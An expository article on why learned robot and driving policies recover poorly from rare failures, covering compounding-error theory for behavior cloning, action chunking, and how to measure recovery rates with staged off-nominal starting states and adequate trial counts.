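# Why learned policies recover poorly from rare failures, and how to train and test recovery

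## Why training data contains few failures

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to its next action. In robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, the policy is now often a neural network. Engineers train it to copy recorded behaviour, or by trial and error with rewards for good results. Either method can produce a policy that handles normal operation very well but trouble badly. Recovery means returning from a state outside normal operation to normal operation, or to a safe stop, without causing new harm. A policy needs examples of trouble to learn to recover, and its training data usually contains few.

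A car that has to stay in its lane illustrates most of the vocabulary. The policy receives a camera image and returns a steering command many times a second. One way to train it is to have it copy an expert, which can be a human or a planning program. While the expert drives, the car records each image together with the expert's steering at that moment. These recordings are called demonstrations. Behavior cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to adjust the policy's network until its steering command for each recorded image is close to the expert's. Reinforcement learning doesn't use these recordings. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward for progress and a penalty for a crash. Training then makes the rewarded actions more likely.

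In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained a steering network by behavior cloning on about 72 hours of human driving. They warned that if the network trained only on the human's driving, the car would "slowly drift off the road". During recording, the expert keeps the car centred, whatever the network would have done. In a rollout, where the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, the car drifts because no expert is there to re-centre it.

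A small steering error can take a policy outside its training data within seconds. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small driving policy in a simulator on recordings of an autopilot with a target speed of 18 miles per hour. Each recording began at most 25 centimetres to the side of the lane's centre and at most 3 degrees off its direction. Suppose the trained policy starts at the lane's centre, points the car one degree wrong and does not correct it. At 18 miles per hour the car moves sideways by about 14 centimetres a second, so it leaves that 25-centimetre band in under two seconds, or fewer than 40 decisions at Kieto's rate of 20 a second. After that, the camera shows the road from positions that the recordings barely cover.

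The car is now in an off-nominal state, meaning one outside normal operation. Covariate shift is the difference between the states in a policy's training data and those it meets when it acts. Compounding error occurs when one mistake leads to unfamiliar states, where further mistakes are more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the horizon (the number of decisions in one rollout), which is 1,200 for a one-minute drive at Kieto's rate. A more powerful network does not remove the problem. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025), a comparison of offline learning methods for driving, found the same failure in a cloned policy built on a Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

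### Three ways out of the lane

Demonstrations almost inevitably lack the policy's own errors, the route just described, because they record the expert's mistakes and the policy makes different ones. An expert who drifts a few centimetres corrects immediately. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists the sources of the policy's deviations: a network too small to reproduce the expert, a finite set of demonstrations, randomness in the world, noisy sensors, and delays between command and motion. None of these affects the expert in the same way. Using a less skilled expert doesn't solve the problem, because recordings of overshot turns contain some corrections, but behavior cloning copies the overshoots too.

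An outside disturbance is anything other than the policy or the expert that pushes the car off course, such as a gust of wind, a pothole, or another car that forces a swerve. Disturbances are rare in ordinary driving, and simulated data often has none. Kieto's recordings contain no traffic, pedestrians or changes of weather, so nothing ever pushed the autopilot off course.

The remaining route to failure is a fault in the environment, which here means everything outside the policy, including its sensors and the machinery that carries out its commands. For example, a camera may lag, a brake may respond late, or lane markings may have worn away. Recording software tends to filter out such faults. Kieto's software dropped any frame in which the camera and the laser scanner were more than one frame or 75 milliseconds apart. This is sensible for clean training data, but it leaves the policy with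 no examples of a badly delayed scan. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that nobody can list in advance every novel situation a robot will meet, so engineers cannot stage all the missing cases.

### What happens to the failures that do occur

Dataset builders discard much of the failure data they collect. To train a network to follow lanes, Bojarski and colleagues kept only the footage in which the driver was staying in a lane. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of data for robot arms and hands, most robot learning datasets are heavily skewed towards successful demonstrations, and their builders frequently discard failed and near-failed attempts or label them only coarsely.

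Collecting recoveries on purpose is slow. *EgoRecovery* (2026) explains that for each one, a person has to stage a failure, check that it is valid, steer the robot by remote control through the correction, and then reset the hardware. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), human operators took over from a failing simulated robot and needed 11.65 attempts on average to complete the set of recordings for one failure. Each failure had a fixed quota of accepted recordings, so this average counts those as well as repeated attempts, and for 70 of the 240 failures the operators never had to repeat an attempt. Most of the effort seems to come from the number of recordings rather than the difficulty of the recovery.

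Failures are easier to collect in simulation than on real robots, so *RoboFAC* (2025), a dataset built to study robot failures, has 8,960 failed runs from simulation and 480 from real robots. Some larger real-world datasets now label errors and disturbances separately. The robot maker AGIBOT reports 5,795 error-state segments, 26,493 disturbance segments and 98,159 labelled stretches of task in the first batch of one 2026 dataset. The segments vary in length, so these counts do not give shares of time, but error states are the smallest group even in a dataset designed to capture them.

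Whether a policy can recover from a failure seems to depend on whether its training data covers that failure. *ArticuBot* (2025) describes a system that opens cabinets and appliances and can correct itself after common grasping and opening failures. The paper attributes this partly to a large demonstration set that covered some of those failure states, and partly to the robot choosing its action afresh at every step. Recovery remained limited outside the covered states, and the paper suggests DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the policy itself reaches, as a possible next step.

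A policy can sometimes recover without having seen examples of recovery. Kieto reports that its driving policy left the lane or even the road, steered back and carried on, although the training data contained no recovery demonstrations and no starting offsets anywhere near that large. However, Kieto describes this only as an observation and gives no recovery rate. The policy also had unusual help, because its inputs included the path of the lane ahead, computed from the car's exact position in the simulator. This makes it easier to return to the lane than having to locate it in an unfamiliar image.

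### Reinforcement learning and the vanishing crash

A policy that learns by trial and error generates its own training data, so that data contains many failures at first and fewer as the policy improves. For example, a driving policy records fewer crashes as it learns to drive better.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each possible action, can return to crashes they had learned to avoid. These networks commonly train on a buffer of recent experience. Once the last crashes have dropped out of the buffer, no update keeps the estimates low for the actions that led to them. Because all states share the same network weights, training on ordinary states gradually changes those estimates, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The policy can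 then start moving towards the crash again. A larger penalty does not help, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the crash. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, since the states that the policy no longer visits become a vanishingly small share of the data. Lipton and colleagues produced the same failure even in a toy problem with two actions and a single number as its state.

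In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent that had mastered the video game Pong still assigned a probability of between one in a billion and 0.3 to an action that the researchers classed as catastrophic. Switching off learning lowered the rate of catastrophes, but removing the randomness from the agent's choices did not.

These experiments are old, used small networks, and measured whether agents avoid failure rather than whether they recover from it. The mechanism requires only shared weights and self-generated data, which current policies trained this way also have, but its strength in them has to be measured separately. If the simulator resets at the moment of a crash, the policy also gets no practice recovering from crashes, because it never acts in the states that follow.

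### How a good score hides the weakness

Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's predictions on recorded data. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy act, so its actions affect the states it sees next. Kieto's policy had an average open-loop steering error of only about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the test frames came from later parts of the same recordings, in which the autopilot was driving, so the figure measures the policy's accuracy in states that the autopilot reached. Covariate shift appears when the policy itself drives, so *From Imitation to Optimization* ran its policies in closed loop.

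Closed-loop scores can miss the weakness too. In the NVIDIA simulator, whenever the car strayed more than one metre from the centre of the lane, a virtual human intervention returned it to the centre. Each intervention counted as six seconds of human driving, so ten in 600 seconds gave a score of 90% autonomy. The score measures how often the car strayed that far, but not how the network would have driven from there, because the reset removed those states from the test.

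The missing quantity is the conditional recovery rate: the share of off-nominal states from which the policy recovers, counted apart from its overall success rate. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 enters an off-nominal state, that the policy recovers from 30% of these, and that every other episode succeeds. Overall success is then

0.999 + 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.9993, or 99.93%.

If one episode in 1,000 is off-nominal on average, a policy that never recovered would score 99.90% and one that always did would score 100%. A test of 1,000 episodes would be far too small to tell the two policies apart.

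The 99.93% also depends on how often trouble arises, which depends partly on the test conditions. The same policy would score lower on rougher roads, even though its recovery skill had not changed.

| Episodes that enter an off-nominal state | Overall success with 30% recovery | Overall success with 90% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.93% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 99% |

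A policy can succeed far less often from failure states than from normal starting positions. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let six robot models attempt simulated household tasks, collected the states in which the attempts went wrong, and started new runs from those states. OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, succeeded in 94.5% to 98.4% of runs from normal starting positions, depending on the group of tasks, but in 15.6% to 32.6% of runs from the failure states. By the benchmark's definition, the task can still be finished from every failure state, so the low rates are not due to impossible starting positions. However, these rates don't estimate how well OpenVLA-OFT would recover from its own mistakes, because many of the states come from other models' failures and it might never reach some of them.

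### Plans that rely on a recovery step

Many designs include a recovery step, such as a robot trying again after its grasp slips or a car steering back after it leaves its lane. The policy has the least training data for the states in which it needs to recover, so its ordinary success rate is the wrong estimate of how often recovery works. If trouble occurs in 1 episode in 1,000 and an engineer assumes that recovery works as reliably as ordinary driving, say 99.5% of the time, the engineer will expect 5 unrecovered failures in a million episodes. If recovery works only 30% of the time, there will be 700, or 140 times as many.

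The state after a failure can also require different behaviour. A failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot somewhere from which the original plan cannot continue, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*. Repeating the practised movement then doesn't help. The cause of the failure is often still present. If worn lane markings sent the car off course, the policy has to use the same markings to get back, now from an angle that its training data hardly contains.

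## How fast errors can compound

Two policies can agree with their expert equally often on recorded states and still perform very differently in a rollout. The difference depends on how long the rollout is, whether the expert could undo a mistake, and whether a small deviation fades or grows by itself. In some tasks, how far the policy falls short of the expert grows in proportion to the rollout's length, while in others it can grow with the square of the length or exponentially.

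The oldest results assign each decision a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over a rollout of T decisions, so it cannot exceed T. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. If a car can only steer left or right, ε = 0.001 means the policy picks the wrong direction for one recorded image in a thousand.

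### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of a cloned policy satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound comes from considering the first decision at which the policy departs from the expert. Until then, the car has followed the expert's route, so the recordings are a fair sample of the states it encounters, and the chance of a departure averages at most ε per decision. The chance of at least one departure over T decisions is therefore at most Tε. After a departure, the car may be in states that the recordings never covered, so the bound assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every remaining decision, or at most T in total. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

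For T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the bound is 10, out of a possible 100. If errors were independent, as in ordinary supervised learning, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, or 0.1.

Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task in which a cloned policy's total cost is (1 − εT)·J(expert) + T²ε, so quadratic growth can actually occur. The formula fits a policy that errs at the very first decision with probability εT and then incurs the maximum cost at every decision. Real errors are usually spread over the run, and a mistake at decision t can affect only the decisions from t onwards. If every decision is equally risky, the worst case is T(T + 1)ε/2, or about 5 in the example, which is roughly half as much but still grows with the square of T.

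An example by Kääriäinen from 2006 comes close to this figure. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own last prediction. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the expected number of mistakes as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

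which is about 4.7 for T = 100 and ε = 0.001. The same formula follows if there are only two possible items and each slip switches the sequence from right to wrong, or back again. About 90% of the sequences then contain no slip at all, and the other 10% contain about 50 mistakes each. A policy with this pattern would look perfect in most tests.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the same failure in a driving game. A linear model predicted the human's steering well enough, and its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, but the car still drove off the road. Neither a weak model nor overfitting was to blame, and more data did not fix the problem.

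The quadratic bound quickly becomes useless as rollouts get longer. Once ε reaches 1/T, the bound is at least T, which is the highest possible cost. For the one-minute drive of 1,200 decisions, the bound is informative only if the policy disagrees with the expert on fewer than one in 1,200 recorded decisions. Bagnell suggests treating T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep having effects. If the effects of every mistake on that drive ended within 40 decisions, the extra cost would be at most 1,200 × ε × 40, or 48 for ε = 0.001, compared with 1,440 under the quadratic bound.

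### Recoverability and the linear bound

The quadratic bound is pessimistic because ε contains no information about how the policy acts after its first mistake. Ross and colleagues measured ε on the states that the policy itself reaches, and obtained

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

Here u is the recoverability: the most that one wrong action adds to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

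The proof uses a series of drives, numbered 0 to T. In drive t, the policy makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. The expert therefore makes every decision in drive 0, which has cost J(expert), and the policy makes every decision in drive T, which has cost J(π). The difference between J(π) and J(expert) is the sum of the T differences in cost between consecutive drives.

Drives t − 1 and t differ only in who makes decision t. The policy makes the first t − 1 decisions in both, so both reach the same states at decision t with the same probabilities, and the expert makes every decision after t in both. If the policy picks the expert's action at decision t, the two drives cost the same, and if it picks another action, the extra cost is at most u. The gap between the drives is thus at most u times the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at decision t. Adding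 up all T gaps gives at most uTε, because ε is the average of those probabilities.

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the bound is 0.2. The earlier bound of 10 used an ε that describes different states, so the two bounds don't show that the policy is fifty times safer. A cloned policy may disagree with the expert once in 1,000 decisions on the recordings and once in three when it is off course. To make the second rate small, an engineer has to train the policy on states that it reaches itself. Forward training does this with a separate policy for each of the T decisions, each trained on the states that the earlier policies lead to, while DAgger uses a single policy.

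The value of u depends on what the expert can do after a mistake:

| Effect of one wrong action | u | Bound on extra cost (T = 100, ε = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| It costs 1 and the expert carries on as normal | 1 | 0.1 |
| The expert needs 10 costly decisions to get back | 10 | 1 |
| It ruins all 100 decisions | 100 | 10 |

Ross and colleagues also relate u to how quickly the effect of the starting state fades while the expert is in control. If it fades exponentially at rate δ, u is of the order of 1/(1 − e^(−δ)). That expression is about 1.6 for δ = 1 and 10.5 for δ = 0.1.

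In the last row of the table, the linear bound equals the quadratic one. If a robot drops a glass, the expert cannot lower the remaining cost by taking over, because the glass is already broken. Later corrections only teach the policy what an expert does once the glass is broken. Corrections recorded before the drop, as the grip becomes awkward, can still help by making a drop less likely.

The bound can also be too pessimistic, because u is a maximum over every action and every state the policy might reach. A single cliff edge on an otherwise safe road raises u for the whole road. The proof needs only the average extra cost of the mistakes the policy actually makes, which may be far lower.

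### Linear growth from cloning alone

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error of cloning alone can grow only linearly with the horizon. The two earlier bounds had suggested that this error grows quadratically and that interaction with the expert makes the growth linear. The 2024 result needs a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every decision. The policy must also be trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

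The argument counts errors by run instead of by decision. Let ρ be the probability that a run contains at least one action on which the policy and the expert disagree. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so ρ is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The expert's recordings can therefore be used to estimate ρ without bias, even though they are misleading about how the policy behaves after a mistake. A run with no disagreement loses no reward relative to the expert, and any other run loses at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn. The expected loss is therefore at most Rρ.

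We still need to show that training makes ρ, the fraction of runs containing any error, small. Suppose a policy makes scattered errors at a rate of 0.001 per decision, in runs of 100 decisions. It disagrees with the expert somewhere in about one run in ten, so a few dozen recorded runs are very likely to reveal the problem. The recordings are likely to miss a policy's errors only if those errors are concentrated in rare runs. For example, a policy might get every decision wrong in 1 run out of 1,000, because that run starts in an unusual place. Its error rate ε is also 0.001, but its expected loss is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, well below the T²ε bound of 10.

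The formal result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails), the loss relative to the expert is at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. If each decision can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss is linear in T. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 runs of 100 decisions guarantee a loss of no more than 1 out of 100. The same number of runs of 200 decisions guarantees no more than 2 out of 200. The constants are probably too cautious for planning a real data collection, but they show that the lost share of the reward does not grow with the horizon.

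However, n counts whole runs, so a fixed number N of recorded decisions provides only N/T runs of length T, and the guarantee is again quadratic in T.

Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this growth in general. They constructed tasks with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which every method loses at least on the order of T/n, even if the expert labels every state the learner visits. Interaction does help when each time step has its own policy, because the number of candidate policies then grows so fast that cloning is quadratic again. The amount of data needed can also become quadratic if the expert is stochastic, meaning that it may act differently in the same state, as human demonstrators usually do. It is linear again if no single action changes the expected outcome by much, for better or worse.

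### Whether the policy class contains the expert

The result also depends on realizability, the assumption that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Bagnell calls this assumption "generally far too strict". For example, a human driver may brake because they remember a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. A policy that receives only the current camera image has no record of the cyclist, so training cannot make it match the driver's braking.

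Without realizability, some error remains even with unlimited data. If this error is a share e of all decisions and training only counts wrong actions, Foster and colleagues bound the resulting loss at about R·T·e and show that this bound is tight in general. For the logarithmic loss they give a guarantee without the factor T, but it depends on the mismatch between whole runs of the policy and the expert. A policy that is slightly wrong at every decision generally accumulates mismatch over the run, so the bound can still grow with T. The same problem arises if training stops before the policy fully fits the data. Their result is therefore more useful when there are too few recordings than when the policy cannot copy its expert.

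Foster and colleagues' experiments satisfied the assumption by design, because the imitator had the same neural network architecture as the expert, with fresh random weights. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the policy chooses one of nine actions from the screen image. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 decisions and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at 1. For a given number of expert runs, the imitator's loss of reward was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly with longer horizons in BeamRider. They suggest that longer runs help because they contain more data, ten times as much at 500 decisions as at 50. In Walker2d, training on squared error worked about as well as training on the logarithmic loss, so the choice of training loss doesn't explain the good result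 there.

Loss also grew with the horizon in Foster and colleagues' other two tasks. The increase was clear when a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the correct order, and slight in a simple game of steering a car around obstacles. They attribute both increases to the expert becoming more complex as the task gets longer, and they found that the size of the expert network's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, grew with the horizon. Many real tasks probably resemble the bracket task more than the walking figure, since a longer household chore usually involves new situations as well as more decisions.

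Querying the expert can help a learner even when the horizon is short. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two decisions, in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule but the correction at the second decision is easy to learn. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule. A learner that can query the expert can get the first action wrong and learn the correction instead, which takes far fewer examples. The task is artificial, as they acknowledge, but it clearly shows that learning to recover from a mistake can be easier than learning to avoid it.

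### Continuous actions

All these results count an action as either right or wrong. This works for discrete choices such as a bracket or a button, but not for a steering angle, because a policy that steers 2.001 degrees where the expert steers 2.000 counts as wrong. It will disagree with the expert at nearly every decision, so ε and ρ are both close to 1 and the bounds don't rule out even the worst possible performance.

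*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of error measure. It studies systems in which a fixed rule, unknown to the learner, computes the next state from the current state and action. The systems are exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when a smooth, deterministic expert controls it. On some such tasks, however, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's data alone can have an execution error that exceeds the error achievable on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Adding random noise with the same distribution in every state doesn't help. The result covers behavior cloning, reinforcement learning from fixed data, and methods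 that infer the expert's reward function without further interaction.

Errors can compound quickly because of how the policy reacts to its own deviations. Suppose a deviation would shrink by 10% per decision if the policy ignored it, but the policy's reaction adds back 20% of the deviation's previous size. The deviation then grows by a factor of 1.1 per decision. One millimetre becomes about 14 metres after 100 decisions and 190 kilometres after 200, although a real robot would hit something long before that. Under quadratic growth, doubling the horizon would multiply the error by only four. The problem may not be visible in the demonstrations, because they record what the expert does on its own path and may contain little about how the action should change a few millimetres to the side.

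A policy that hardly reacted to deviations would avoid exponential error growth, since the system is stable by itself. The proof shows why such a policy can't always match the expert on the recorded states. It uses two possible systems, both stable without control and each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which one it faces. Each expert's behaviour stabilises its own system and destabilises the other. A policy that closely matches the expert on the recorded states destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors then grow exponentially.

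Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a difficult system of this type, in which the expert keeps one coordinate at exactly zero. A network trained with squared error to imitate the expert drifted further and further away. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Acting at random or not acting at all gave larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

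Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger negative result for systems that may be unstable. No method that learns only from the expert's trajectories can rule out exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it trains. A robot balancing on two wheels is unstable, because a small lean grows unless the controller acts. The negative results for stable systems depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If the dynamics are known, there are ways around the problem, although they may take an impractical amount of computation.

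These are worst cases. Continuous actions remove the general guarantee, but errors on a given task may compound much more slowly. Clones that Foster and colleagues trained on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no significant growth in loss up to 500 decisions.

Rounding the actions into a fixed set of values does not guarantee that errors grow slowly. Even if the policy matches the rounded expert exactly, the rounded expert is a different controller from the original, and the dynamics can amplify the difference. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) constructs an example in which rounding makes a constant-sized error in two regions of the state space, while its average error over the expert's states is still small. An average over recorded states would therefore miss the regions where rounding does damage.

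### Spread-out data and action sequences

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the expert is smooth and stabilises the system, and if its trajectories are spread out enough to cover the area around the usual path. This holds even if the system is unstable by itself. It does not contradict the result for unstable systems, which does not assume such coverage. Spread-out data show the learner how the expert's action changes when the state shifts, which narrow demonstrations do not. Kieto's recordings show this only for a narrow strip of road around the lane's centre.

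Action chunking is another way to limit error growth. The policy predicts the next several actions and executes them before observing the state again. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy that executed 4 or 8 actions at a time did better than one that chose each action separately.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains why executing actions in chunks can work in a stable system. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step under fixed commands, but the policy's reaction triples it at each new observation. If the policy observes at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 per step. With chunks of 11 steps, the factor is 3 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.94 per chunk, so the deviation dies away. The chunks can be fairly short, because the necessary length grows only logarithmically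 with the quantities that describe the system's stability. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the trajectory error stays bounded relative to the error on the expert's states, however long the run.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) concludes that chunking helps because the policy predicts the expert's actions from past states. The paper tests whether the benefit comes instead from a shorter effective horizon, since a policy that decides once every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions. It compares chunked policies with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an earlier state. A delayed policy performed comparably to a chunked one, even though it makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy.

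It also shows how much chunking helps when deviations are not assumed to fade. For deterministic, smooth dynamics in general, the error of an ordinary cloned policy can grow as 2^T, and the worst-case error of a policy with chunks of k actions must grow at least as fast as (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100, the first is about 10³⁰ and the second, with chunks of 10, is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, which is still far too large for any robot to tolerate.

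Chunking reduces how much a policy amplifies its own errors, but it also hinders recovery from outside disturbances, because the policy cannot respond to a push or a slipping grasp while it carries out a chunk. Which effect matters more depends on whether the robot's problems come mainly from its own small errors or from those disturbances.

### Four questions to ask about a task

- Are mistakes reversible? Put the system into the state that follows a typical mistake, let the expert take over and add up the extra cost. This estimates u for that mistake. If the expert can't save the task either, effort is better spent on preventing the mistake than on recording what to do after it.
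- Are the dynamics stable? In a simulator, run the same commands from two starting positions a few millimetres apart. If the gap closes, chunking has theory on its side. If it widens quickly, narrow demonstrations give no protection, and the engineer needs spread-out data, a good model of the dynamics or access to the expert.
- Are the actions discrete? If so, and the expert is deterministic, count the held-out expert runs in which the policy disagrees with the expert at least once. If 2% of runs contain a disagreement, the expected loss is at most about 2% of the largest possible reward, subject to sampling error. With continuous actions this count is meaningless, and only closed-loop runs will do.
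- Can someone query the expert in states that the policy reaches? If so, those labels give ε on the policy's own states, and the linear bound applies with the measured u. If not, the quadratic bound is the fallback for discrete actions, unless the conditions that Foster and colleagues set out hold.

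## Measuring recovery separately from ordinary performance

To measure the conditional recovery rate, an engineer lists off-nominal states and starts the policy in them instead of waiting for it to reach them. The engineer decides in advance what counts as recovery and reports the recovery rate against the size of the deviation. The policy's own actions must determine what happens in each trial, because open-loop scores can be misleading, as Waymo researchers found with their driving model ChauffeurNet.

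### Choosing the starting states

The list should include states that follow from the policy's own errors, from outside disturbances and from faults in the environment. Engineers can find the first kind in logs of earlier rollouts, but they usually have to stage the other two, for example by pushing the simulated car sideways or delaying a sensor. For software agents, they can use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure at a chosen point.

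Kieto proposes a test of this kind for the lane-keeping car. It takes a point on the lane's centre line, with position (x₀, y₀) and direction ψ₀, and places the car at

(x₀ − Δy · sin ψ₀, y₀ + Δy · cos ψ₀), pointing in the direction ψ₀ + Δψ.

Here Δy is the sideways distance from the centre line and Δψ is the heading error. The proposed offsets are 1, 2 and 3 metres to either side, and the proposed heading errors are 0, 15 and 30 degrees in either direction. That makes 30 starting positions for each point on the road. The largest offset is 12 times the offset at the start of the training recordings, and the largest heading error is 10 times the heading error at their start.

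The formula sets the car's position and heading but not its speed or its recent past. Kieto's policy receives the last five frames, and after a reset the software fills all five with copies of the first. If the car had really drifted three metres, the five frames would show the drift. A tester can avoid this problem by taking over the steering of a moving car for a second or two, pushing it off course, and handing control back to the policy.

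A recovery test is unfair if it starts from a state that no driver could recover from. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) divides a car's states into three groups. From states in the first group, the existing policy never collides. From those in the second, it would eventually crash, but a better policy could return to safety. From those in the third, no candidate policy can return to safety. To find the first group, Guan and Li start with every state that is not a collision. They then remove each state from which the policy's next action leads to a collision or a removed state, and repeat until nothing changes. This method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In realistic traffic, they use neural networks to approximate the groups.

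Guan and Li also trained corrections that apply only in the second group. On 1,708 simulated urban scenarios, the corrections cut the original policy's safety incidents by 48%. This suggests that about half of the incidents began in states from which the car could still have recovered.

A simpler check is to let the expert take over in the same states, as an engineer does to estimate u. Suppose the car is 3 metres off centre and travelling at 18 miles per hour, pointed 30 degrees away from the lane, so that it moves away from the lane at 4 metres a second. Even if the expert turns back firmly, with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car moves out about 2 more metres before it is parallel to the lane. The expert will probably recover on an open road, but it won't next to a wall. States from which the expert also fails should be counted separately, because including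 them would lower the policy's recovery rate for reasons unrelated to the policy.

### Deciding what counts as recovery

The definition needs a target region, a time limit and a list of events that end the trial, such as a collision. In Kieto's proposal, the car recovers if it gets within 0.5 metres of the lane's centre and 5 degrees of its direction in 5 seconds, without a collision, and stays there for 1 second. Engineers should fix these numbers before the first trial so that they aren't tempted to extend the limit for a car that reaches the target region after 5.4 seconds.

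The 1-second hold is too short to exclude a car that is only passing through the target region. On a straight road at 18 miles per hour, a car pointing just under 5 degrees off the lane's direction moves sideways at about 0.7 metres a second. It takes about 1.4 seconds to cross the one-metre-wide region, so it would count as recovered while heading out of the other side of the lane. Checking the car's position again 10 seconds later would catch this.

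A safe stop needs its own definition, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction is not safe. Kieto's criterion gives no credit for stopping. Where stopping is acceptable, the report should count returns, safe stops and failures separately. If it combines returns and safe stops, a policy that brakes in every unfamiliar state could score 100% without ever returning to its lane.

Kieto recommends reporting the recovery rate and the time to recover for each combination of offset and heading, to show where recovery fails. A single average depends heavily on the choice of starting states. Suppose a policy recovers from 98% of 1-metre offsets, 60% of 2-metre offsets and 10% of 3-metre offsets. If the test uses each offset equally often, the average is 56%. If 90% of the deviations on the road are 1 metre, 9% are 2 metres and 1% are 3 metres, the policy recovers from about 94% of them.

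### Recoveries without recovery data

Kieto has not run this test, so the only evidence is the recoveries the author noticed. The project later added a generator of recovery routes, but it cannot explain those recoveries, because its 4,350 training windows date from a week after the released policy. DAgger recordings cannot explain them either, because the training set contains none.

The observations show that recovery is possible without recovery data. They do not show how often it happens, because Kieto did not log the deviations and nobody can count those that ended badly. Kieto also saw the recoveries on empty roads, where a car that drifts into the opposite lane has time to come back.

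The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Kieto hypothesises that the autopilot's small corrections at the start of each recording generalise to larger deviations, helped by the laser scanner and by the path of the lane ahead, which the policy receives as input. Removing that input would not by itself test the path's contribution, because the simulator also drew the path's points on the road, where the camera recorded them. Kieto proposes training one policy without starting offsets, one with the present offsets and one with explicit recovery routes, and comparing their recovery rates. If the first recovered as well as the second, the small corrections would not explain the recovery.

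### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy's true recovery rate is p, the probability that it recovers in all of n independent trials is pⁿ. For p = 0.99, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 recoveries in 299 trials support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the policy recovers from more than 99% of such states. Dividing 3 by the failure rate to be ruled out gives the approximate number of trials needed, here 3/0.01 = 300.

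| Recovery rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Ordinary episodes for the no-failure test, if 1 in 1,000 goes off-nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 2,995,000 |

Starting in the failure states saves a lot of time. Three hundred 6-second trials take half an hour of simulated driving, whereas 300,000 ordinary episodes take 2,500 hours if each lasts 30 seconds, like Kieto's recordings.

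The no-failure test is also hard to pass. A policy with a true recovery rate of 99.5% gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.9% does so 74% of the time. An engineer who expects an occasional failure should plan for the larger number of trials from the start.

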